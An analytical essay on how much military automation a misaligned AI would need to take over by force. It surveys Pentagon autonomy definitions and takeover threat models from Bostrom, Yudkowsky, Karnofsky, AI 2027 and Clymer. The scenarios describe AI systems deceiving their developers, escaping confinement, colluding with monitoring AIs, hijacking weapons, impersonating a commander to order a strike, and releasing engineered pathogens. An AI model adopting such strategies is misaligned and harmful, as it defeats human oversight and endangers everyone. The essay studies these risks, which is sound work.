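# How much military automation would make an AI takeover by force possible

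## What would winning by force require of an AI?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against the will of the people who built or govern them. Writers on the subject mostly worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A takeover need not involve extinction or fighting. An AI might get its way by persuasion or fraud, or because people depended on it too heavily to refuse. In a takeover by force, the AI defeats the people who would otherwise stop it, or convinces them that it could defeat them.

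Software cannot carry a rifle or drive a truck by itself, so to win by force an AI needs machines that can do such things, people who do them on its orders, or a weapon that makes armies irrelevant. Analysts disagree about how much of a country's military must already run without people before this becomes possible. The automation threshold is the degree of automation at which a given analyst thinks a misaligned AI could win, and it ranges from no automation to the automation of an entire industrial economy.

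Much also depends on how capable the AI is. Human-level AI, often called AGI (artificial general intelligence), can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, and a superintelligence far exceeds the best people at it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other means large enough to achieve complete world domination. This advantage is relative to everybody else, so a superintelligent AI could in principle lack it, for instance if a rival AI were just as capable.

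People use "AGI" loosely, which makes claims about when armies become vulnerable hard to compare. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Wikipedia's definition refers to virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra discussed both definitions in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, after another commentator claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 more or less qualified as AGI. She thought it did not, since it could not yet manage a profitable vending machine, but she did not find the question very interesting and tries to avoid the term. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she recalled panellists who expected AI to match the best human experts at everything within five years. When she pressed them on what would follow from that, they fell back on the idea that AGI was more or less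 here. Wikipedia's definition is also incomplete for judging whether an AI could win by force, because it covers only cognitive tasks and an AI could meet it even if no robot were nimble enough to change the track on a tank.

### Five functions of an armed force

Military power can be split into five functions: weapons, command, supply and maintenance, manufacturing, and control of territory and people. Any one of them could be automated while the others still needed people. Some of the examples that follow are much closer to reality than others.

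Weapons are the furthest along in automation. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since about 1990, detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters without an operator choosing the particular target.

Command means deciding what to attack, with what, and when to stop. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that armies have squads, platoons and companies mainly because of the limits of human cognition, since no commander could give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers. Software that took over command would direct 10,000 drones at once and change the plan as the enemy moved. Officers might still set the general direction, but they could not intervene in real time. Scharre thought this was several decades away.

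Most examples of automated supply and maintenance are plans. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that on October 1, 2026, acting US Army Secretary Adam Telle told the Army to speed up the fielding of several kinds of autonomous systems, including watercraft for resupply, by fiscal year 2028. An uncrewed boat that brings ammunition ashore would do a small part of this work. Automating all of it would also require machines that load the boat, refuel it and repair its engine.

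Manufacturing without people has so far only been described. Cotra describes robots that mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct the buildings and power sources the chips need. She was describing what AI systems would need to keep copying themselves with no humans around, but a drone factory also needs chips and electricity, as well as motors and explosives.

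The last function is control of ground and people. After the fighting subsides, soldiers stand at crossroads, search houses, guard prisoners and decide who may pass. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems with uncrewed or AI-centred capabilities, including TAIWS, a border defence robot that India's army has demonstrated. The paper also describes how a patrol by such a robot could go wrong if the robot mistook warning shots for an attack and fired back. To do this work without human soldiers, robots would have to handle both that situation and more routine ones, such as a person sitting down in the road.

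An army's ability to operate without people is also a matter of degree. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra asked how many humans it would take to sustain a given population of AIs, and whether those humans would need expertise of their own or could follow the AI's directions. The same questions apply to an army. One that can use any mechanic with a headset and step-by-step instructions is easier for a misaligned AI to control than one that cannot move without its own experienced officers.

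### Degrees of weapon autonomy

The vocabulary for automating weapons is more exact than that for the other four functions, largely because of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). (The department has also been called the "Department of War" since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.) The directive's terms fit fairly well onto a ladder of four steps.

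| What the person does | Pentagon term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steers the weapon from a distance | Remotely operated platform | An FPV drone, flown through its own camera |
| Chooses or approves the target; the weapon can do the rest | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Anduril's Altius drone, as its maker described its use in 2023 |
| Watches, and can stop an attack the weapon has begun | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | A warship's air defence in automatic mode, with a crew able to override it |
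| Switches the weapon on | Autonomous weapon system | The Harpy |

An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon can find, rank and track potential targets and time the shot, but an operator must select the target. A drone with terminal guidance, software that steers it over the last stretch to the target, is therefore still semi-autonomous if a person picked the target.

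However, one selection can cover many killings. The operator may choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, though a type of tank is too general to count. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

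The Pentagon classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous even though a person can veto their actions, so official figures for "autonomous weapons" may include them. Academics tend to say a human is "in the loop" where the Pentagon would say a weapon is semi-autonomous, and "on the loop" where it would say operator-supervised. US policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition, but it does not require a human in or on the loop. Scharre observed that American officers strongly believe in keeping humans in the loop, but that this is not official policy. The wording could also change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days from June 2026 to update the directive that sets this policy, and ordered annual reviews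 of it.

The number of drones in a war therefore doesn't show how many autonomous weapons are in it. Drones account for an estimated 70% or so of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times from September 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many of the drones choose whom to kill. When Scharre spoke of tens of thousands of drones on the front lines, he added that people were flying most of them remotely and that the drones were not working together in any real way.

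Counting drone models does not show how automated a military is either, because the same weapon can operate in different modes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to crash into) may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. Anduril's Altius can run a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but in 2023 its chief executive described an operator who made the final call on every attack. People sometimes disagree afterwards about which mode a weapon was in. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the weapon was fully autonomous, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

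### Capability, deployment and control

Arguments about military automation often fail to distinguish whether a machine can do a task, whether anyone has deployed it for that task, and whether a misaligned AI could direct it.

Cotra uses power plants to illustrate the difference between capability and deployment. AI might become able to build and maintain them with robots while humans still did the work by hand. If all the humans then died, the AI systems might struggle to get robots to the grid in time. She expects such gaps to last a couple of years at most in the AI industry, because companies will race to automate their own production. It is much less clear that the gap would be as short in armies. Scharre describes militaries as conservative about new ways of fighting, partly because nobody knows what works until there is a war, although he also expects competition in speed to push humans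 out of some decisions.

An AI's control over weapons matters most for a takeover, and a weapon's level of autonomy is a poor guide to whether an AI could control it. Countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. Such a system can pick its own targets, but a misaligned AI in a distant data centre cannot use it without a connection to it. A remotely flown drone has almost no autonomy, but it follows commands sent over its radio link, so an AI could fly it after taking over the link or being given the pilot's job by an army. People would still have to charge the batteries and launch the drone, so the AI would depend on those other functions too.

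According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy. Those rules constrain soldiers, but an AI that gained control of a weapon's settings could ignore them. The Department of Defense also requires protection against tampering and hacking, and clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions off. These are sensible precautions against enemies and malfunctions, but passing the ordinary tests would not show that they would hold against an AI that was better at hacking than the people who tested them.

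The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, so it does not cover the resupply boat, and it is unclear whether it covers planning software. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That seems right for assessing takeover risk, because an AI that controlled the chain could do more harm with ordinary missiles than one that controlled a few advanced drones.

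### Four kinds of answer

Few analysts say explicitly how much military automation a takeover by force would require. Most describe a scenario in which the AI wins, or argue that it would win, and leave the reader to infer which of the five functions machines perform by then and whether the AI controls those machines. The answers fall into four groups.

- No military automation is needed: a sufficiently capable AI could win even if people still ran every weapon, depot and factory, which is close to Bostrom's account.
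- A controllable part of the forces is enough: the AI could win with the automated units it can direct, while people still run the rest.
- Most of the forces must be automated: the AI could not win until machines did most of the fighting and most of the work behind it.
- The industrial base must sustain itself: the AI would need mines, power plants and factories that maintain and enlarge themselves without people, much like what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and infrastructure that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died.

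## Did early writers on superintelligence think armies mattered?

Most early writers on superintelligence did not think armies mattered. From the 2000s until the early 2020s, the best-known writers on AI takeover assumed that a superintelligent AI would invent its own weapons and would need little or no military automation to take over by force. They therefore had little reason to ask how many existing weapons could run without people.

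Some of the earliest writing did discuss armies. In his 1997 conference paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued that artificial general intelligence and self-replicating factories would upset the stalemate that nuclear weapons had created. If one state could fully automate its military production, its rivals would feel pressure to match the build-up at once or strike first. Gubrud had in mind states using AI against each other. Later writers on misaligned AI still discussed self-replicating machines but mostly left out armies.

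### An AI that builds its own machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated most openly that the threshold was zero. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in an academic volume on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008) suggested that an AI might think a million times faster than a person because neurons are much slower than computer chips. Human hands would seem hopelessly slow to such an AI, so it would look for what he called "rapid infrastructure", a way to manipulate the physical world quickly and on a large scale.

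Yudkowsky's draft of August 2006 gives an example of how an AI might acquire molecular nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of machines that assemble products atom by atom and can copy themselves. The AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs and emails the matching DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which already advertised a 72-hour turnaround. It uses payment, blackmail or deception to get one person to mix the vials that arrive by courier. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that can take instructions and builds better machines. Yudkowsky imagined that all this might take about a week, or over 19,000 years of thinking time for an AI sped up a millionfold.

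An AI with such technology, he wrote, "need not bother with marching robot armies or blackmail or subtle economic coercion". It could take apart everything on Earth, people included, and use the atoms for something else. The plan needs one person who can be fooled and has a postal address. It uses no drones or missiles, so it makes no difference whether a human or a computer controls such weapons.

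Yudkowsky did not claim that events would follow this route. He said it was only one he had thought of, and that a smarter mind would find a better one or switch to another if somebody blocked it. That is a fair point, but it makes the claim hard to test, because anyone who refutes one step can be told that the AI would do something else. He had another reason for assuming that the AI could do almost anything. He was asking how to design a safe AI, and he regarded absolute power as a conservative engineering assumption. In his view, an AI that would hurt people if it had magical powers is badly designed. An engineer may sensibly design a bridge for a heavier load than any truck will put on it, but that load is a poor estimate of what trucks weigh. Yudkowsky's assumption is similarly little evidence of what an AI could do to a real army.

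Part of the first step has since happened. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold program largely solved the problem of predicting the structures of single proteins, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to its developers and to a pioneer of protein design. Nobody has used these tools to bootstrap molecular nanotechnology, but no superintelligence has been available to help.

### Bostrom's takeover, phase by phase

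Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a more systematic account, listing six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He counts a skill as a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of global civilisation combined, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary.

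Military force comes up under two of the six superpowers Bostrom lists. Under technology research, he says the AI could create a powerful military force. Under hacking, he says it could hijack infrastructure and military robots, and steal money and computing power. The robots are one example of what a very good hacker could take, and the rest of his argument works just as well in a world without them.

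His takeover scenario has four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI" that gradually becomes more useful for improving itself. People still do most of the work and could presumably switch it off. The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the AI does most of the work on itself. This sets off an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of improvements in which each makes the next easier, and the AI acquires whatever superpowers it lacked.

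During covert preparation, Bostrom's AI makes a robust long-term plan and hides its intentions from its programmers so that they don't shut it down. If they have confined it, it escapes. Armed forces could still matter in this phase, because soldiers could seize a data centre if their government knew that it had to, but the AI prevents this by deception.

The last phase, overt implementation, starts once the AI is capable enough that it no longer needs secrecy. The AI might begin by killing all humans with a weapon it has already designed and put in place. Bostrom's example is a self-replicating device that spreads around the world in undetectably small amounts and then produces poison gas or mosquito-sized robots at a set time. Because the attack would come everywhere at once, an army would have no front to defend and no time to move.

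Bostrom does consider an AI that instead hacks into existing weapons or gains power through politics and financial markets. He grants that this would save it the trouble of inventing new weapons, but he suspects that it would be needlessly slow compared with machinery that works at molecular speed. So he saw hijacking an automated army as possible but probably inferior. Automated forces could even get in the AI's way, because the opening strike in his story also eliminates any automatic systems that could offer intelligent opposition. It is therefore fairly safe to infer that an AI could take over without any military automation, but only under Bostrom's conditions that it has no intellectual peers and faces no effective safety measures.

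In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), the philosopher Gregor Betz laid out the argument of Bostrom's book premise by premise. One premise is that a seed superintelligence has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring every resource on Earth under its control. Bostrom focuses mostly on the cognitive means and derives the physical ones from them, a step that critics have disputed. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their great power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. A superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, much stronger but unable to control it.

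Participants in the reading group added that people 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people now but far less power, because they lacked writing and the knowledge people have built up since. This supports Davis's case that intelligence alone isn't enough, but it is less reassuring about AI, which would start with most of that knowledge from its training data.

### A larger role for existing forces

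Some writers thought an AI would care a good deal about military power on the way to superintelligence. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018), Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argue that military strength is a convergent goal, one that is useful to an AI almost regardless of what it ultimately wants. They reason that while an AI is improving itself, other AI projects might overtake it and governments might attack it, so it would want to be able to fight or at least to bargain from strength. This could mean nuclear strikes on a rival's computers, or blackmail. Even a benevolent AI might arm itself for these reasons.

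Turchin and Denkenberger thought that how strongly an AI would want weapons depends on how fast it improves and how many rivals it has. If it leaps ahead of everyone in a week, it hardly needs an army. If it improves over years among competitors, it needs protection in the meantime, which a national defence programme could provide. They expected the AI's drive to arm itself to merge with the development of national defence, because a superintelligence developed in a military setting would have a faster start. They did not say how automated the military would have to be, and their other work suggests that there may be no single answer. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* says that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at each level of AI capability. A fairly weak AI would have to use weapons that people had already built, while a strong one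 might make its own.

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala argued that people should worry about AIs that fall well short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. An AI with only a "major strategic advantage" could still cause a catastrophe for human society, which on a common definition means at least ten million deaths. A misaligned AI that seized one country's missiles could conceivably cause a catastrophe on that scale and still lose the war that followed.

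Sotala's lower bar makes existing weapons more relevant, because an AI would need far fewer of them to kill ten million people than to rule the world. However, a major strategic advantage is not yet a takeover, since people might recover and regain control. The lower bar therefore helps us judge when an AI could cause a disaster by force, but is less helpful for judging when it could keep what it had won, unless the disaster left nobody able to resist.

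### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thought the danger did not depend on superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he summarises Bostrom's superpowers and then asks what would happen if AIs had roughly human abilities. He leaves aside why they would turn on people and supposes that "for some weird reason" humans keep building AIs that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity.

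Karnofsky starts from the premise that a human-level AI could do any intellectual work that a person can do remotely from a computer. He then argues that training such an AI would take far more computing power than running it, so its developer could run an enormous number of copies as soon as training ended. Using figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run several hundred million copies for a year each, more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces.

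In the third step, the copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, and their population might reach billions. Karnofsky concludes that a population of that size with human-like skills would be "a civilization-level problem" if it wanted to disempower people.

The result depends heavily on the cost of running a copy. If a copy cost 100 times as much to run, the same budget would support about three million copies, not much more than the US armed forces with their reserves. Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions would give him a higher figure than the one he used, and the copies could still multiply. But starting with fewer copies would give people more time to notice.

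Karnofsky next considers how the AIs could survive long enough to fight, since people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. He argues that they need at least one "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and factories. They could recruit people through deception, threats or honest promises of better treatment later, and have them rent the property in their own names. Or they could fake their records, so that the company that owned a server farm thought its AIs were working for it. From there they could make money, develop weapons and build military equipment. As the headquarters grew more dangerous, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. AIs all over the world would then join the fight, including those that people were relying on for their defence.

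Karnofsky responds to the common objection that AIs have no bodies by arguing that they could recruit human allies, make money and operate robots and military equipment remotely. He thinks we should be as worried about AIs without bodies as we should be about a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the Internet.

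Karnofsky's comparison of AIs to people on another planet is a good reply to anyone who believes that software cannot do serious harm. But he is arguing for something harder to show, that AIs could "defeat" humanity, meaning they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. People on another planet could not imprison anybody without helpers or machines on Earth, and neither could AIs. His argument therefore depends on the AIs' headquarters and its factories, which take time to build.

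He expected AIs to be operating large numbers of robots by default, and perhaps military drones and aircraft, which he thought could make it fairly easy for them to defend a piece of territory. But he wrote that this "isn't strictly necessary" for the situation to be dangerous. Even if people restricted human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers, a single AI might break into enough servers to copy itself, find a few human allies and grow from there. His threshold for military automation is explicitly zero, although he thinks automated forces would make the AIs' job easier.

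Karnofsky also considers whether a balance of power among many companies and governments with their own AIs would protect people. He grants that it would help against many dangers from new military technology, but not if the AIs side with each other against humans. His reply depends on the assumption that AIs everywhere share an interest in overthrowing people and can coordinate.

### The zero threshold in 2025

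Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the older argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare a war against a superintelligence to a game against a strong chess program, in which an amateur can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. They also tell a story, not meant as a prediction, about an AI called Sable. It escapes from its developer, works through people and money online, and releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. People become dependent on AI for treatment and labour, and Sable goes on to develop far more advanced technology. It never has to win a battle. Biological weapons are also central to Joshua Clymer's takeover story from the same year.

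MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* describes the general pattern of a takeover by artificial superintelligence (ASI). The AI would avoid alarming its developers or the wider world until it was confident that a first strike would succeed. Meanwhile, it would improve its software and get more and better hardware. Any visible activity before the strike would probably serve to sow chaos or distract important people. As with Bostrom, the reader has to infer that the threshold for military automation is zero, but the inference is easy, because a government that does not know it is at war will not use its army, whether people or machines control the weapons.

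### How fast could an AI turn ideas into weapons?

All of these arguments depend on the AI inventing a decisive weapon and building enough of it before people find out and stop it. If an AI can do that, it hardly matters how automated today's forces are. Otherwise, it has to take over existing weapons or wait while factories make new ones.

Sarah Constantin objects to the invention part. In *Rethinking AI*, she writes, "Experimental science and hardware engineering require, y'know, experiment". She doesn't believe that papers, manuals and diagrams contain enough information for an AI to invent things that work on the first try. She is hardly a reflexive sceptic, since she admits in the same essay that she seriously underrated the AI industry and wrongly expected AI-trained industrial robots not to happen.

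Her objection seriously weakens Yudkowsky's one-week scenario. The AI only learns whether its proteins work after someone mixes them. If they don't, it needs a new order from the laboratory, and thinking a million times faster wouldn't speed up the delivery. A hundred failed rounds at 72 hours each would take 300 days.

Others doubt the technology itself. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal investigated Yudkowsky's more recent example, microscopic machines made of diamond-like material. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" seems to be Yudkowsky's own, but the idea came from scientists who hoped to develop revolutionary nanotechnology and faced the difficult question of how to build it. Nobody has built such a machine so far. In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, another blogger, bhauth, disputed Yudkowsky's view that biological materials are weak because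 weak forces hold their molecules together. bhauth points out that the forces between the cellulose fibres in wood are individually weak but add up over a large surface. If evolution's materials are better than Yudkowsky thinks, an AI has less room to outdo living things.

Defenders of the zero threshold can answer that bacteria and algae are tiny machines that copy themselves from common materials, so physics permits such machines. But evolution took billions of years to produce them, and the argument needs an AI to make something better within weeks or years.

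A similar dispute concerns thinking speed. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Jacob Cannell argues from his work on the brain's efficiency that an AI on ordinary hardware could not outthink people by as much as Yudkowsky supposes. A reader replied that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory and still outcompete or destroy humanity. That seems right, but a brain that size would be easier to find than a stolen copy of an AI on a rented server, and it would need as much electricity as a factory.

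The stronger reply to Constantin is that the AI doesn't have to succeed in a week. It could run many experiments at once and hide their purpose for years from laboratory staff who thought they were doing ordinary research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Experiments would still limit the pace, but a few years could be enough. The objection about experiments is therefore strong against a takeover that starts and ends within a week, but much weaker against an AI that can prepare for years without being suspected.

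But more time also helps the defenders. In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, while the economist Robin Hanson expected progress to come from many improvements spread across the economy. If Hanson is right, weaker AIs will have made many of the same discoveries before any AI is able to attack, and governments may by then have detectors, vaccines or better weapons than today's. These defences help people only if the AIs running them are on the side of humans, which Karnofsky doubts.

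In *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), Roko Mijic argues that fairly straightforward advances in drones, robots, cyberweapons and bioweapons would be enough for an AI to kill people en masse. The title refers to the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges while technicians saw normal readings on their screens. In his scenario, a superhuman AI secretly gains control of all the leading AI companies and persuades one of them to deploy useful robots. Within a few years, the rival powers all use such machines in their economies and armies. At that point, he writes, there are "probably many different ways" to kill people.

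Mijic's scenario avoids most of the objections about nanotechnology, but it gives armies a role, and the AI has to wait for people to automate them. Mijic thinks that killing people would be easier than automating the economy, which the AI would want done first so that the economy kept working after the workers died. A commenter replied that people should then regulate what AI can control, such as robot factories, killer drones and virus laboratories, and worry less about its intelligence. That would be good advice if people could tell in advance which machines were dangerous and who really controlled them, but Mijic's scenario assumes that they couldn't.

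An engineered disease is the hardest case for the sceptics. Doubts about diamond machines do not apply to it, because it requires no new physics or robots, and nature has already produced some very deadly diseases. It would also kill both soldiers and drone pilots. But a disease cannot maintain a power station, and *Yudkowsky's Golem* objects that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would presumably wait until it could survive without human help.

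## How automated are armies in the takeover scenarios of 2024 and 2025?

Two scenarios from 2025 differ on whether an AI would wait like that. In AI 2027, published that April by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, the AI kills humanity only after robots can run the economy without people. In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, the AI attacks when there is one robot for every million people, and it depends on human recruits for years afterwards.

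Kokotajlo's and Clymer's scenarios contain dates, numbers and particular weapons, which the older literature mostly lacked. Neither Kokotajlo nor Clymer set out to say how much of an army has to run without people, but readers can see who or what is fighting, commanding, supplying, manufacturing and policing when the AI wins.

### An AI that can afford to wait

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its own models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, to speed up its research. DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is a few months behind. In September 2027, OpenBrain researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. The next month, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, which begins the scenario's race ending. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. In the scenario's other ending, the slowdown, a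 small committee of people keeps control.

Up to this point the scenario contains little military automation. In late 2026 the Department of Defense expands its contracts with OpenBrain for hacking, data analysis and research, but its bureaucracy slows integration. In August 2027 the president is still unsure whether it is safe to let AI into command-and-control networks. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the scenario's notes that the military has tried older models for surveillance and data analysis but has not yet added the latest ones to those networks.

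By December 2027, Agent-5 is a superintelligence that advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. It could plausibly launch a coup immediately, but it judges this too risky because people could probably still "pull the plug". Kokotajlo and Lifland add that humans still lead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons. Agent-5 also gains very little by hurrying, because it would lose only a tiny fraction of the resources it hopes to reach if it started colonising space a few years later, while a failed coup might stop it for good.

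Yet Kokotajlo and his co-authors also say this month was probably the last in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. So the point of no return comes before the robots arrive and before the generals agree to take humans out of the loop. People lose control because nobody in a position to switch Agent-5 off wants to. Officials rely on its advice, the AIs meant to monitor it are obsolete or colluding with it, and China is close behind.

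Kokotajlo and his co-authors argue that this doesn't require superhuman persuasion, and that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is doubtful, because lobbyists often win contracts for their clients, but Agent-5 needs the president to stop worrying about a danger he had noticed in August, which had since made the front page when a whistleblower leaked a memo about it to the *New York Times*.

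The armed forces change quickly in 2028. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using its own AI to build terrifying drones, missiles and robots, and promises them weapons within a few months that could resist anything China produces. The commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop, which existing American policy does not forbid. China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing.

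Kokotajlo and Lifland list some of what Agent-5 might offer the armed forces. Small attack drones would need no radio signal, and spies could smuggle them to within a few kilometres of data centres and bases. A few thousand undersea drones could follow an enemy's nuclear submarines and attack them all at once. Copies of Agent-5 would also analyse intelligence and take on command, since it beats every human strategist in war games. The undersea drones would particularly help Agent-5 itself, because nuclear weapons were one of its reasons for not attempting a coup in December, and the armed forces are now having it design machines that could neutralise them.

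Both countries also set up special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and the government waives bureaucratic rules. People do much of the building at first, following Agent-5's instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and the rest goes to weapons and consumer goods.

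In 2029, the two countries agree to end their arms race and replace both their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The agreement is really a bargain between the two misaligned AIs. By mid-2030, factories and solar panels have spread so far that the remaining humans are in the way. Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

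In the summary of AI 2027, the AI strikes "once a sufficient number of robots have been built". No other scenario comes as close to stating an automation threshold for a misaligned AI, but the summary gives no number. If robot output had stayed at a million a month, there would be about 18 million robots by mid-2030, or one for every 450 people. The number in the story must be much higher, because the robot economy at least doubles every year.

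The AI also seems to have enough robots well before it strikes. By late 2029, everyone knows that the AIs would overpower humanity if they turned on it. Consensus-1 waits unusually long because it cares so much about certainty, so the date of its strike reflects its patience more than the number of robots it needed. It could have reached that number at any point between December 2027, when a coup was possible but risky, and late 2029.

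In AI 2027, most of the robots do no fighting. A disease kills nearly everyone, and armed drones kill the survivors. The other robots are needed to run the mines and power stations afterward. Agent-5 and its successor want to keep growing, so they need an economy that works without people, but an AI that only wanted to defeat people might not. AI 2027 therefore illustrates well the view that the industrial base must sustain itself, but it doesn't show that an AI could not win with less automation.

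Kokotajlo and his co-authors revised the scenario's dates in 2025, but their notes from that year don't concern robots or armies. In July they moved their median date for an AI that can outdo the best human programmers a year and a half later. In November they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. A December note corrects a graph of AI capabilities. The delay could still matter militarily, because people would have more time to build robots and automate their armies before superintelligence arrived.

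### An AI that cannot wait

Clymer, an AI safety researcher, says his story is his "worst nightmare", not a prediction. The dates of its war and pandemic have now passed, and they conflict, since the war begins in July 2026 and the pandemic follows two weeks later, in June. In March 2026 the AI, called U3, secretly takes control of the data centres of the company that built it, and it soon has copies running in other countries. Companies are making cheap robots as fast as they can, but in August people still outnumber them a million to one, which would mean only about 8,000 robots in the world.

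U3 cannot be as patient as Agent-5 because it has serious rivals. Other AIs are improving every day, and some that are loyal to people are warning that U3 is dangerous. Clymer writes that U3 cannot wait for heads of state to deploy it into their militaries. In AI 2027, the only comparable AI is China's, and it strikes a deal with Agent-5 against the humans. How many robots an AI has when it attacks therefore depends partly on how long its rivals let it wait. In Clymer's story, rivals leave U3 no time to get an army, whereas Turchin and Denkenberger expected rivals to make an AI want one.

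U3 uses disease instead. It sets up biotechnology companies with human staff and real boards. The laboratory workers follow its instructions through earbuds and think they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but they are making a mixture of pathogens. One is a mould built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, to which people and animals have no immunity. Clymer calls the weapon an equaliser, because it would bring people down to U3's level of physical control. However, he doesn't think it would guarantee victory, because submarine crews and pilots in shelters would survive, and the remaining armed forces might destroy U3's factories while they were still small.

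U3 expects to win that fight, but it first improves its odds by getting the human armies to damage each other. It plants evidence that convinces the CIA that China is about to invade Taiwan, and convinces China that the United States is about to attack its AI supply chain. Then it calls an American warship in the voice of a commander and orders a strike on a Chinese base. The officer checks the authentication codes, which match, and approves the attack. Within two weeks, both countries have used up most of their conventional long-range missiles. U3 had hoped for a nuclear war, but officials are too suspicious of how the fighting started to escalate that far.

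U3 can command a warship even though nobody has automated command. The crew fire because they trust the voice and codes they receive, so no weapon has to choose its own target. The deception would be much harder to repeat once the two governments shared what they knew, which in Clymer's scenario they begin to do only after the pandemic starts.

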